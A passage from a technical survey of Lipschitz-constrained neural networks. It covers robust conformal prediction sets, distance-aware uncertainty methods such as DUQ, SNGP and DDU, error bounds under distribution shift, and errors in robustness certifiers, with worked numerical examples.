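| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | CAS | 2.30 | 94.6% | 2,615 s per run |
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | lip-rcp | 1.89 | 92.8% | 10 s per run |

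The CIFAR-10 comparison is fairer than the ImageNet one because both methods used the same 1-Lipschitz network. On ImageNet, CAS returned all 1,000 labels every time, but its network differed from lip-rcp's and had no special training to handle noisy images. On CIFAR-10, the difference in set size is much smaller, although lip-rcp is still about 260 times faster. Massena and colleagues did not tune the amount of noise for CAS, and doing so might have produced smaller sets.

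A set of 111 labels is too large for most uses, even though it excludes almost 90% of the ImageNet classes. Engineers who need small sets can keep ordinary prediction sets and measure how much an attack could reduce coverage. Massena and colleagues do this by taking a second group of held-out examples and counting how many true labels would stay in their sets after the largest possible rise in score. After a correction for sampling error, this count gives a lower limit on coverage that holds with high probability for every attack size at once. Massena and colleagues also found a mistake in the proofs of similar limits in two earlier papers, which both reused the calibration data without allowing for its randomness.

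Lip-rcp's guarantees apply only to Euclidean distance, and the radii in the table are at most a fifth of the usual 36/255. At 36/255, the allowance for an attack on ImageNet would be seven times as large, and the prediction sets would grow even larger. Massena and colleagues leave larger radii to future work.

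## Recognising unfamiliar inputs by preserving distance

The coverage guarantee for prediction sets holds only if new inputs come from the same source as the held-out examples. If a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles, receives a photograph of a house number, every answer it can give is wrong, but softmax still divides all the probability among those ten classes. Some researchers therefore want a network to show how far an input is from its training data. They usually measure this distance between features, the numbers that the network computes just before its final layer.

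The usual detection score is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

### Feature collapse

A network with a small Lipschitz constant can still map unfamiliar inputs to the same features as familiar ones. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example. Each input has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, which rarely fall outside the range −3 to 3, and the label depends only on the sign of x₁. A network can classify as well as possible using x₁ as its only feature, and this feature has a Lipschitz constant of 1. But the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1000) then have the same feature, so no later layer can tell them apart, even though (1, 1000) is almost a thousand units from anything in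 the training data.

Van Amersfoort's team named this problem feature collapse. Ordinary training encourages it, because a classifier loses nothing by discarding information that doesn't affect the label. An upper bound on change does not prevent it, since even a network that maps every input to a single point satisfies the bound. Detection also needs a lower bound, so researchers use the bi-Lipschitz condition. If h maps inputs to features, the condition is

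L₁ · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · ‖x − x′‖ for every pair x, x′,

with L₁ above zero.

Suppose every familiar test image is within 5 of its nearest training image, and every unfamiliar one is at least 10 from every training image. A familiar image's features are then within 5L₂ of some training image's features, while an unfamiliar image's features are at least 10L₁ from those of every training image. These two ranges are guaranteed not to overlap only if L₂/L₁ is below 2, so a lower bound L₁ that is positive but tiny is of little use.

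### What a residual block guarantees

Most methods get their lower bound from residual blocks, which compute x + g(x). Suppose g has a Lipschitz constant of at most c, with c below 1, and take two inputs a distance d apart. The two values of g differ by at most cd, so adding them to the inputs changes the distance by at most cd. The block's outputs are therefore between (1 − c)d and (1 + c)d apart.

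The factors multiply from block to block. With c = 0.1, ten blocks change any distance by a factor between 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 and 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6. With c = 0.9, the factor is between 10⁻¹⁰ and about 613, which guarantees almost nothing. Once c reaches 1, the lower bound is zero. For example, g(x) = −x makes the block's output constant, so a residual connection alone does not prevent collapse.

A small c limits what the blocks can compute, because each one can change its input only slightly. In one dimension, for example, no stack of such blocks can compute −x, since every block preserves the order of its inputs.

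Layers that reduce the number of dimensions cannot have a positive lower bound. ResNet-18, for example, turns the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image into 512 features. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, any continuous map to fewer dimensions sends some pair of opposite points on every sphere to the same output, so L₁ must be 0. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) note in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* that a network can still approximately preserve distances after a large reduction. This is possible for a limited set of points, such as a collection of photographs, but a detector also has to handle inputs that its designers did not anticipate.

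### Distance from a class centre

Van Amersfoort's method, deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), replaces softmax with distances. The network keeps a centroid for each class, a running average of the features of that class's training images. Each class has its own matrix, which transforms the features before the comparison. If D is the mean squared difference between an input's transformed features and the centroid, the class's score is

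K = exp(−D / 2σ²).

With σ = 0.1, a D of 0.01 gives a score of 0.61 and a D of 0.09 gives 0.01. The network predicts the class with the highest score, and treats the input as unfamiliar if even that score is low.

To discourage collapse, DUQ adds a penalty to the training loss whenever the slope of the summed scores is above or below 1. On "two moons", a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, penalising only slopes above 1 left the network confident far from the data.

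However, the sum of the scores is a single number, so at each image the penalty controls the sum's slope in only one direction. A CIFAR-10 image could still change in the other 3,071 directions without changing its features. Van Amersfoort's team acknowledges that collapse remains mathematically possible and calls its explanation of the penalty speculative.

With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and SVHN's house numbers as the unfamiliar data, the penalty raised DUQ's AUROC from 86.1% to 92.7% and lowered its accuracy by one point. An ordinary softmax classifier scored 90.6%. The penalty made much less difference when the familiar images were FashionMNIST's small grey pictures of clothing and the unfamiliar ones were MNIST digits. DUQ scored 94.8% without the penalty, 95.5% with the best penalty weight and 93.4% with the heaviest. The ordinary classifier scored 84.3%, so nearly all of DUQ's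 advantage on this pair came from the rest of the method.

DUQ has been hard to train on datasets with more classes. Two groups that compared it with other methods could not get it to converge on CIFAR-100. One group attributed this to noisy centroids, since each class has few images. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) instead attributes the difficulty to the gradient penalty. The paper replaces the penalty with spectral normalisation and, with careful tuning, trains the whole network.

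### A Gaussian process on normalised features

Liu and colleagues also put a distance-based layer at the end of the network. In an ordinary classifier, confidence grows with distance from the decision boundary, whether or not any training examples are nearby. Suppose the training features lie near −1 and 1 and the margin is twice the size of the feature. The network is then 88% confident at 1 and more than 99.9999% confident at 10, where it has seen no data.

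The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) limits the spectral norms of the hidden layers and replaces the last layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty depends on distance from the training examples. In the simplest case, with one example whose value is known exactly, the variance at distance d is 1 − exp(−d²), which is 0 at the example, 0.63 at distance 1 and 0.9999 at distance 3. High variance pulls the class probabilities towards equality. The exact calculation requires too much computation for a large training set, so SNGP uses an approximation that needs only one run of the network.

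Giving every class equal probability is the safest prediction for an unfamiliar input if its true label could be anything. Liu and colleagues prove this for the Brier score by treating the problem as a game against an opponent who picks the worst possible labels. The rule can be too cautious, though, because a network that has learned about trucks can reasonably favour "truck" for its first pickup.

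Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, tested the two changes separately on the two moons dataset. With spectral normalisation alone, the network was still confident far from the data because of its ordinary last layer. With the Gaussian process alone, it was still confident near the unfamiliar points because their features had collapsed onto familiar ones. Only the combination fixed both problems. However, a lower bound was possible because this network expanded two input coordinates to 128 hidden values, whereas image classifiers usually reduce their inputs to fewer values.

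### Fitting a density after training

In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) asked whether the special output layers were necessary. Their method, DDU, trains an ordinary softmax classifier with residual connections and spectral normalisation, then fits one Gaussian per class to the training features. DDU treats a new input as unfamiliar if its features have low density under these Gaussians.

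DDU keeps softmax to measure ambiguity. A digit that could be a 4 or a 9 should have spread-out class probabilities but a high density, because the training set contains digits like it. DUQ does not separate ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones, because a digit halfway between two centroids is far from both and so looks unfamiliar.

The table gives the AUROC scores, in percent, that Mukhoti and colleagues report as averages over 25 runs. All the networks are Wide-ResNets, and the ensemble averages the predictions of five separately trained networks.

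| Familiar | Unfamiliar | Softmax | DUQ | SNGP | DDU | DDU without spectral normalisation | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 94.4 | 93.7 | 94.0 | 97.9 | 96.1 | 97.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.4 | 85.9 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 90.9 | 92.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | 88.4 | 86.8 | 90.0 | 91.1 | 90.6 | 90.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 77.4 | – | 85.7 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 79.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | 81.5 | – | 78.9 | 83.1 | 78.1 | 83.0 |

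DDU has the best score of any single network on every pair. DUQ does worse than plain softmax on all three of its pairs, and SNGP does worse on two of its five. On ImageNet-O, a set of photographs chosen to fool ImageNet classifiers, DDU with a ResNet-50 scores only 59.4%, while softmax scores 50.7%, which is close to guessing.

### Detection without the constraint

Removing spectral normalisation from DDU lowers the score by less than two points on four of the five pairs. Most of DDU's success therefore doesn't depend on the upper bound that spectral normalisation is meant to provide.

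Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that sensitivity matters more than smoothness, and that residual connections supply the sensitivity. They support this by comparing the Wide-ResNet with VGG-16, an older network without residual connections. When both are trained on CIFAR-10 without spectral normalisation, feature density detects SVHN with an AUROC of 96.1% for the Wide-ResNet and 89.3% for VGG-16. But VGG-16 is also less accurate, at 93.6% compared with 96.0%, and differs in other ways. Residual connections also don't guarantee sensitivity when g is unlimited.

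The best evidence for the constraint is the drop from 83.1% to 78.1% on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, but preserved distance may not be the cause. On CIFAR-100, spectral normalisation also raised ordinary accuracy from 80.3% to 81.0%, and softmax's AUROC on SVHN from 77.4% to 85.4%. Softmax does not measure distance from the training data, so spectral normalisation seems to have changed what the network learned in other ways too.

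### Setting both bounds directly

As the ten-block example shows, limiting each block separately can give a very loose guarantee for the whole network. In *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks*, Kinoshita and Toyoizumi (2024) control the whole map with two numbers, α and β. A network computes a convex function F(y) that includes the term ‖y‖²/(2β). For each input x, the program finds the y that maximises y · x − F(y) and outputs y + αx.

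In one dimension, the best y is the point where the slope of F equals x. That slope rises by at least 1/β for each unit increase in y, so raising x by 1 raises y by at most β and never lowers it. Adding αx to y therefore gives an output that rises by between α and α + β for each unit increase in x. In higher dimensions, the distance between two outputs is between α and α + β times the distance between their inputs.

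The upper bound is tight in practice. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi trained several designs to imitate a function with a sudden jump, which requires the steepest slope allowed. With a limit of 50, their network reached 99.9% of the limit, compared with 32.5% for spectral normalisation and 14.6% for orthogonal layers. However, the program must solve a maximisation problem for every input, and the basic design can represent only the gradients of convex functions. It therefore cannot represent a 90-degree rotation, even though a rotation preserves every distance exactly.

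They then replaced DUQ's gradient penalty with this network. On two moons, increasing α shrank the region of high confidence around the training data, as hoped. With FashionMNIST as the familiar data, AUROC rose from 86.2% to 89.6% on MNIST and from 90.0% to 96.4% on NotMNIST, a collection of letters in many typefaces. But they set α to 0 for these image tests. The network had an upper bound of 3 and no positive lower bound, so a guarantee against collapse cannot explain the improvement.

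The older methods are still in use. *probly* (2026), a software library for models that estimate their own uncertainty, describes DUQ and DDU. Its DUQ settings include the σ of 0.1 and the penalty weight of 0.5 that van Amersfoort's team used for CIFAR-10 in 2020. It describes DDU's features as approximately bi-Lipschitz because of spectral normalisation and residual connections.

### Uncertainty when conditions change gradually

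Detection tests usually compare two separate datasets, but in practice the data often change gradually, as when a car drives from midday into dusk. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) tested whether these methods become less certain as their predictions get worse. Some of their tests used CIFAR images and street scenes with increasing amounts of noise, blur and other damage. They also trained networks on midday scenes from a driving simulator, then lowered the sun below the horizon and increased the rain.

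Most of the methods do not produce probabilities, so Postels and colleagues could not compare stated confidence with accuracy. They instead call uncertainty well calibrated if it is higher for wrong predictions than for right ones. The table shows the chance, in percent, that a wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty than a right one. Monte Carlo dropout runs the same network many times with different neurons switched off.

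| Method | Damaged CIFAR-10 | Damaged CIFAR-100 | Damaged street scenes | Simulated dusk and rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 78.2 | 76.2 | 81.5 | 85.4 |
| DUQ | 77.3 | – | – | – |
| SNGP | 83.3 | 78.8 | 83.3 | 85.3 |
| DDU | 67.3 | 63.5 | 73.1 | 46.7 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 86.6 | 81.8 | 84.6 | 84.3 |
| Ensemble | 85.0 | 82.4 | 83.5 | 86.3 |

DDU, the best single network in Mukhoti's detection tests, is the worst method here and does slightly worse than guessing in the simulator. SNGP beats softmax on the three damaged datasets and roughly ties with it in the simulator. Dropout and ensembles do well, which agrees with an earlier benchmark, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, 2019). It found that some methods that average over several models work well on shifted data, while calibration after training falls short.

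A possible reply is that Mukhoti and colleagues designed DDU to use density to decide whether to trust the softmax probabilities, whereas Postels and colleagues ranked predictions by density alone. A street at dusk, for example, can look unfamiliar and still be easy to label. Its low density correctly signals that the image is unfamiliar, but counts against DDU when the task is to find mistakes.

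The reply defends DDU as a detector of unfamiliar inputs, but someone relying on a car's camera also needs to know which predictions are wrong. Postels and colleagues argue that features contain much information unrelated to whether a prediction is right. They note that SNGP, the one distance-based method that did well, derives its uncertainty from its predictions.

Bui and Liu's *Density-Softmax* (2024) multiplies the logits by the feature density, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. This amounts to temperature scaling with a different temperature for each input, so confidence falls as density does. Bui and Liu report results competitive with the best existing methods on shifted CIFAR and ImageNet data. But their proof of distance awareness concerns distances between features. If the network maps an unfamiliar image to the same features as a familiar one, both images get the same density and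 confidence.

Postels and colleagues also varied the strength of each method's constraint and tested the networks on MNIST digits rotated by up to 180 degrees. DUQ's ranking tended to get worse as its penalty got stronger, with a correlation of −0.83 between the penalty's strength and the ranking's quality. SNGP and DDU showed no clear benefit from a stronger constraint. If preserving distance were what made uncertainty reliable, a stronger constraint should have helped. Only MIR clearly improved, and it trains the network to keep enough information to reconstruct its input, without relying on a chosen distance.

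### Whether pixel distance is worth preserving

Postels and colleagues suspect that the constraint's strength matters so little because Euclidean distance between images is not meaningful. For example, raising every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 moves it a distance of 5.5 without changing what it shows. About one in twenty CIFAR-10 images has a neighbour from another class within 4.58, so brightening one of these images moves it farther than swapping it for that neighbour. A network with a high lower bound must change its features in response to the brightening, which can make the object harder to recognise.

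Pixel distance can also make a strange image look familiar. Suppose training images vary independently around an average image, each at a distance s from it. In a high-dimensional space, two such images are typically about √2 · s apart, so the average image, a featureless blur, is closer to each of them than they typically are to one another. A network that preserved distances perfectly would therefore treat the blur as more familiar than a typical new photograph.

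Liu and colleagues argue that the bi-Lipschitz condition usually leads a network to preserve meaningful distances instead of pixel distances. They say the upper bound stops the network from reacting to meaningless changes, and the lower bound stops it from ignoring meaningful ones. But both bounds apply equally in every direction of the input, so the condition alone cannot distinguish a change in brightness from a change in the shape of an ear. Their theory assumes a suitable distance, which spectral normalisation does not provide.

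The choice also depends on the task. In van Amersfoort's toy problem, x₂ could be a medical measurement, and the network should flag a value of 1,000. If x₂ were the temperature on a distant planet, the network would be right to ignore it. The training labels are the same in both cases, so someone has to specify which changes matter. Designers already do this to some extent when they choose convolutions, which treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears in an image.

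### An experiment that would isolate the constraint

Existing comparisons usually change several things at once. Spectral normalisation affects accuracy as well as distances, and replacing VGG-16 with a residual network changes the architecture. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi's design allows a cleaner test because it sets the upper and lower bounds separately. Researchers could fix the upper bound at 3, raise the lower bound from 0 to 2, and leave the output layer and training data unchanged. They would need to compare the networks at equal accuracy and over many runs, since many published differences are only a point or two.

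The test should also check for collapse directly. A search program could start from an unfamiliar image and adjust its pixels until its features match those of a training image, while keeping it far from all the training data. If the search succeeds as easily in a supposedly constrained network as in an ordinary one, the constraint is not preventing collapse. A detector that measures only the pixel distance to the nearest training image would show whether that distance separates the datasets at all.

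If AUROC rises with the lower bound across several pairs of datasets, the improvement comes from preserving distance. If a lower bound of 0 works just as well, as the FashionMNIST results suggest it might, the improvement must come from the upper bound, the architecture or the way the detector scores the features.

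## Bounding error when the data change

A Lipschitz constant might help estimate how many more mistakes a model will make once the data have changed. A detector that flags unfamiliar inputs can warn a user but doesn't provide this estimate. If a model's loss, the penalty for each prediction, changes slowly as the input changes, then shifting a whole dataset slightly cannot raise the average loss by much.

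### The least average movement

The Wasserstein distance measures how far a dataset has moved. It is the smallest average distance between paired examples, over all ways of pairing the old examples one to one with the new ones. If the old inputs are 0, 1 and 2 and the new ones are 0.5, 1 and 3, pairing them in order gives the smallest average, so the distance is (0.5 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.5.

Suppose both members of each pair have the same label, and the loss for a fixed label is K-Lipschitz in the input. Within a pair, the loss then differs by at most K times the distance. Averaging over the pairs, and using the best pairing, gives

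average loss on new data ≤ average loss on old data + K · W,

where W is the Wasserstein distance. *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) contains this proof for any Lipschitz function. No bound that uses only K and W can be smaller in general. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025) includes a proof that, if the loss keeps rising at its steepest rate however far the input moves, the worst shift of size W raises the average loss by exactly K · W.

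*TRACE* (Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) states the bound for data whose labelling rule stays the same, but that condition is not quite enough. Suppose the correct label is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for the rest, and a model always answers 0. For a fixed label, its loss does not depend on the input, so K is 0 and the bound allows no rise in loss. If every input moves from −0.1 to 0.1, the rule stays the same, but the inputs cross a class boundary and their labels change from 0 to 1. The model goes from always right to always wrong, and its loss rises from 0 to 1.

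One remedy is to count only shifts in which every input keeps its label as it moves. Another is to include the Lipschitz constant of the true function, as *Knowledgeable Language Models as Black-Box Optimizers for Personalized Medicine* (2025) does for a model that predicts a number. If the true function has constant K₁ and the model has constant K₂, their difference has a constant of at most K₁ + K₂, which replaces K in the bound.

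### When the labelling rule changes

A hospital may also start to label the same scans differently. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, handle this with a second term. Their argument leads to

new loss ≤ old loss + L · a · S₁ + b · S₂.

Here L is the network's Lipschitz constant, and a and b limit how fast the loss changes with the network's output and with the label. S₁ is the Wasserstein distance between the inputs, plus a penalty that makes the best pairing unique. S₂ is the average difference between labels within those pairs. In the example where every input crosses zero, S₂ is 1, so the bound now allows for the rise.

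The bound depends heavily on the choice of loss. Suppose there are two classes and the network's predicted probabilities always stay between 1% and 99%. Cross-entropy then has a = 100 and b = 4.6. If L is 1 and the inputs move by only 0.05, the input term alone is 5, which exceeds the largest possible loss of 4.6.

Older bounds have a different extra term. *On the Lipschitz Continuity of Set Aggregation Functions and Neural Networks* (2025) uses a bound from Shen and colleagues (2018), which adds the lowest combined error that a single model could reach on the old and new data. Measuring that error requires labels for the new data. Zhao and colleagues (2019) instead compared the old and new labelling rules at the same inputs. Chen and Xia object that this comparison has no definite value when the two datasets don't overlap. For example, if all the old photographs show midday scenes, they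 don't determine how the old rule would label midnight ones.

Pairing nearby examples avoids that problem, but estimating S₂ still requires labels from the new data. Anyone who has those labels can measure the new error directly. The bound is therefore more useful for finding out why a model got worse than for predicting its error, since it separates the effect of moved inputs from the effect of changed labels.

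### What the bound gives for photographs

A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values. Raising each by 0.02, about five of the usual 256 brightness levels, moves the image a Euclidean distance of 0.02 × √150,528 = 7.8. If this happens to every photograph, W is 7.8. With K = 1, the bound limits the rise in average loss to 7.8, which is no constraint if the loss cannot exceed 1. The bound stops being informative once the brightening reaches two-thirds of a level.

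If the data shift by 0.05 on average, an average loss of 0.10 can rise to at most 0.15, which is a useful limit. But 0.05 is a very small shift. Brightening only one photograph in 155 by 0.02 would produce it.

Even K = 1 is hard to achieve for classification. The error rate isn't Lipschitz, because an answer jumps from right to wrong at the decision boundary. A common substitute is a loss that equals 1 if the correct class trails, 0 if it leads by at least m, and a value in between for narrower leads. This loss is never below the error rate, and its Lipschitz constant is K = √2 · L/m. A 1-Lipschitz network therefore has K = 1 only if m is 1.41, which corresponds to a certified radius of 1. The best LipNeXt model reaches that radius on 22.4% of ImageNet photographs, so the average loss would be high even before the data changed.

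Using all the certified radii gives a better limit. In the worst case, a shift that moves images by 0.05 on average moves only the least robust ones, each just far enough to change its prediction. The 512-million-parameter LipNeXt has an ordinary accuracy of 92.7% on CIFAR-10, and certified accuracies of 81.7%, 68.6% and 55.8% at radii of 0.141, 0.282 and 0.424. A conservative calculation assumes that images with radii below 0.141 are misclassified without being moved, and that those with radii between 0.141 and 0.282 need to move only 0.141. Misclassifying all of these images uses 0.0185 of the 0.05 average. The remaining 0.0315 is enough to move another 11.2% of the images by 0.282 each. Accuracy therefore stays above about 57%, apart from sampling error in the test set, for any shift of this size that keeps the labels the same.

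The Wasserstein bound is the same for a harmless shift and a harmful one of the same size. If a model uses only the first coordinate of its input, moving all inputs by 1 along the second coordinate does not change the loss, while moving them by 1 along the first may raise it by K. The bound is K in both cases. Similarly, the bound for brightening is the same as for the most damaging change of length 7.8 that an attacker could find.

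### Guarantees for chosen kinds of change

A distance designed for a particular kind of change can make the bound much more useful. In *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) measure colour shifts in doublings instead of differences in pixel values. Doubling all the red values in an image counts as a distance of 1, even if the pixel values change a lot.

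Their method applies one random colour shift to each image before classifying it. Two images that differ by a small colour shift then have overlapping clouds of random versions, and only the parts that don't overlap can make their chances of a correct answer differ. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and a Wasserstein shift of ε, accuracy falls by at most

erf(ε / (2√2 · σ)),

where erf is the error function of statistics. For small shifts this is about 0.4ε/σ. As in randomised smoothing, the noise sets the Lipschitz constant, here about 0.4/σ, whatever the network's own constant is. With σ = 10, one of the settings that Kumar and colleagues use, a shift of one doubling lowers accuracy by at most 4 points.

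Noise that strong usually makes one colour channel hundreds of times brighter than the others, so the classifier receives little more than that channel. In the limiting case, Kumar and colleagues keep only one randomly chosen channel, rescaled to full brightness. A colour shift then has no effect, so the certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 87.1% for shifts of any size. Rotating the hues by a random angle likewise removes the effect of hue shifts, with a certified accuracy of 87.9%. That is close to the accuracy they measured under random hue shifts for a network trained with the same noise.

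The guarantee comes from discarding the information that the shift alters, and it covers only that kind of shift. A blurred image, for example, is infinitely far from the original by this measure, because no hue rotation can produce a blur. Kumar and colleagues say that such fixed distances may not suit subtler changes, and they leave changes in weather and facial expression to future work.

### Measuring overlap instead of movement

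Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, avoid distances between images altogether. They use the Hellinger distance, which compares how much probability the old and new data give to each possible example. If those probabilities are p and q, then

H² = 1 − the sum of √(p · q) over all examples.

H is 0 when the two sources are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. For a classifier with error rate e on the old data and a shift of at most H = ρ, the new error rate is at most

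e + 2ρ(1 − ρ²)√(2 − ρ²) · √(e(1 − e)) + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − 2e),

provided that ρ² is at most 1 − √e. A classifier with an error rate of 10% can reach at most 20.0% at ρ = 0.1, 32.4% at ρ = 0.2 and 74.8% at ρ = 0.5. The network's Lipschitz constant does not appear, so the bound works for a network of any size. Weber and colleagues computed certificates for a large ImageNet classifier and for the language model BERT.

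Suppose two classes go from equal shares to 60% and 40%, a Hellinger distance of 0.071. With an old error rate of 10%, the bound on the new error rate is 16.8%. The true rate can reach only 12%, even if every mistake is in the class that grew. The bound is looser because it also covers every other kind of shift with the same Hellinger distance.

The other case idealises an experiment by Weber and colleagues, who trained a classifier on digits whose colour reveals the label, then mixed in digits with the colours swapped. In the idealised version, the classifier is always right on the original digits and always wrong on the swapped ones. If 10% of the digits are swapped, H is 0.227 and the bound is exactly 10%, the true error rate.

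Weber and colleagues also compared their certificate with two based on the Wasserstein distance, one of which uses the model's Lipschitz constant. They tested small networks on overlapping clouds of random points, shifted by a known amount. Both Wasserstein certificates became looser as the networks grew, but theirs did not. This setting favours their method because two such clouds still overlap heavily after a small shift, and H can be calculated from a formula. For photographs, they describe estimating H as largely an open problem. Kumar and colleagues object that measures like H reach their maximum when the old and new data don't overlap at all. A Wasserstein distance still depends on how far apart the two sets are, although the resulting bound may be too loose to be useful.

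The coverage guarantee of prediction sets fails when the data change. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) bounds the loss of coverage using the Wasserstein distance W between the old and new scores. The bound also needs a limit on the density of the old scores, because many scores just below the threshold could cross it together after a small shift. If that density never exceeds C, coverage changes by at most √(2CW). For example, if the old scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and W is 0.005, coverage of 90% can fall no lower than 80%. As in lip-rcp, a Lipschitz bound on the scores turns a limit on the input shift into a limit on W, as long as the inputs keep their labels.

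All these guarantees require a limit on the size of the shift, set before the new data arrive. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) treats that limit as an explicit assumption, separate from the quantities that a program computes. A hospital can't use a guarantee of 90% accuracy "for shifts up to 0.05" if it doesn't know how far its next scanner will shift the images.

### Distances between features

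Anjidani and colleagues measure transport distances between the network's features because, they say, distances between raw pixels are often "semantically meaningless." Using features can also give a tighter bound. If the final layer and the loss together have Lipschitz constant K, the average loss rises by at most K times the Wasserstein distance between the old and new features, as long as the transport only pairs features with the same label. This bound doesn't require a Lipschitz constant for the layers that produced the features.

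But feature collapse can hide a harmful shift. Suppose a network maps a pedestrian at night to the same features as an empty road by day. The feature distance is 0, but the labels differ. In Chen and Xia's bound, which applies equally to raw inputs and features, the harm then appears in the label term instead of the input term, and measuring the label term requires labels.

TRACE addresses the related problem of checking whether a model retrained on new data has become worse on the old data. Anjidani and colleagues bound the change with four terms: two for the gap between training loss and true loss, one for the difference between the models' outputs, and one for the shift in the data. To make the shift term computable, they replace K with the 99th percentile of the slopes at held-out examples. About one in a hundred of these examples has a steeper slope, so the percentile is not an upper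 bound on K.

The slopes concern pixels while the distance concerns features, so combining them also requires a conversion factor, which is 1 by default. A proof would need a lower bound on the ratio of the network's output distance to its input distance, and that bound is 0 for layers that reduce the number of dimensions. Anjidani and colleagues report that a score built from the output difference and the shift reliably identifies harmful updates in image tests. This supports using TRACE as a warning system, but it is not a guarantee.

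Estimating the Wasserstein distance from samples is also difficult. In the standard result that TRACE relies on, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of examples and d the number of dimensions. Halving the error takes 1,024 times as many examples in 10 dimensions and 2⁵¹² times as many in 512 dimensions. Chen and Xia note that the usual estimator overestimates the distance in high dimensions, and propose a correction.

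### New data from the same source

The same argument can bound the error on fresh examples from the training source, because a training set is a slightly shifted version of that source. The gap between training loss and true loss is at most K times the Wasserstein distance between the training set and the source. That distance shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d), where n is the number of training examples and d is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10, n is 50,000 and d is 3,072, so n^(−1/d) is 0.996, and by this measure 50,000 images are hardly closer to the full population than one image is.

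Other bounds use the margins as well. The bound on the gap in Bartlett and colleagues (2017) grows with the product of the layers' spectral norms and the length of the inputs, and shrinks as the margin and √n increase. AlexNet's product bound is 36 million, and it trained on about 1.28 million photographs. Even if its margins equaled the length of its inputs, that part of the bound would be about 32,000, while an error rate cannot exceed 1.

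Fixing the network's constant at 1 removes the largest factor from the bound, but the bound still grows with the number and width of the layers. Béthune's group trained a 1-Lipschitz network to fit random labels almost perfectly, so a small constant alone can't explain good performance on new data, and the explanation must also include the margins.

### Noise, blur and other corruptions

Everyday damage to an image is usually far too large for a Lipschitz bound to be useful. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 moves a 224 by 224 colour image a Euclidean distance of about 19, two and a half times as far as the brightening did. Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether smoother networks cope better with such damage.

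Even for very simple models, the Lipschitz constant alone doesn't determine how much a particular change in the data affects the output. For example, two models could each multiply an image by a fixed pattern of length 1 and add up the result, one using a smooth pattern and the other a fine checkerboard. Both have a Lipschitz constant of 1, and random noise changes both scores by the same typical amount. But blurring barely affects the smooth pattern's score, while it removes most of the detail that the checkerboard's score depends on.

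In the thesis on Lipschitz continuity, Luo studies this kind of difference through frequencies. Fourier analysis represents a function as a sum of waves, and each wave's steepest slope is its height times its frequency. For example, 0.5 sin(2x) + 0.1 sin(30x) has a steepest slope of 1 + 3 = 4, and the smaller but faster wave contributes the 3. Luo derives a bound of this form on the Lipschitz constant and reports that low-frequency signals lead to small gradients and high-frequency signals to large ones.

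Luo also calculates a "spectral robustness score" from the frequencies in the images. The method removes different combinations of frequency bands and credits each band with its average contribution, using the Shapley value from game theory. Suppose we measure contribution by accuracy, and a network scores 10% with neither band, 50% with low frequencies only, 30% with high frequencies only and 90% with both. The low band adds 40 points on its own and 60 when the high band is already there, so its credit is the average, 50. The same calculation gives the high band a credit of 30.

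Natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies. Luo combines the credits into one score per network and reports that the scores correlate with published corruption errors and with errors measured under corruptions and adversarial attacks. The scores reflect which frequencies a network relies on, not its Lipschitz constant. The correlations are across different networks, so differences in architecture or training could affect both the scores and the errors.

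Bui and Liu make a more direct claim for the constant. Their method, Density-Softmax, trains its feature layers to be 1-Lipschitz to improve accuracy on shifted data. The training penalty pushes the slope at the training images towards 1, whether it is above or below, and does not guarantee a limit elsewhere. They support the claim with the certified-radius theorem, but common corruptions are often much larger than a certified radius. The full method also changes the output layer, so its results on damaged images don't isolate the effect of the constant. Training one architecture at several fixed constants and comparing corruption errors at equal accuracy on undamaged images would isolate that effect.

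## What a certificate says about a system in use

A proof about a network's Lipschitz constant does not by itself establish a claim about a deployed system. The program that computes the bound may contain errors, and the computer running the network rounds numbers, which can invalidate the bound. Even if the bound holds, it covers only small changes to the input, measured by one chosen distance, and the system may fail in other ways.

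### Errors in the certifier

In 2021 Leino and colleagues released software that trains networks to have small Lipschitz bounds and then issues certificates for their predictions. Tobler, Syeda and Murray found three flaws in the software that an attacker could exploit (*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, 2025).

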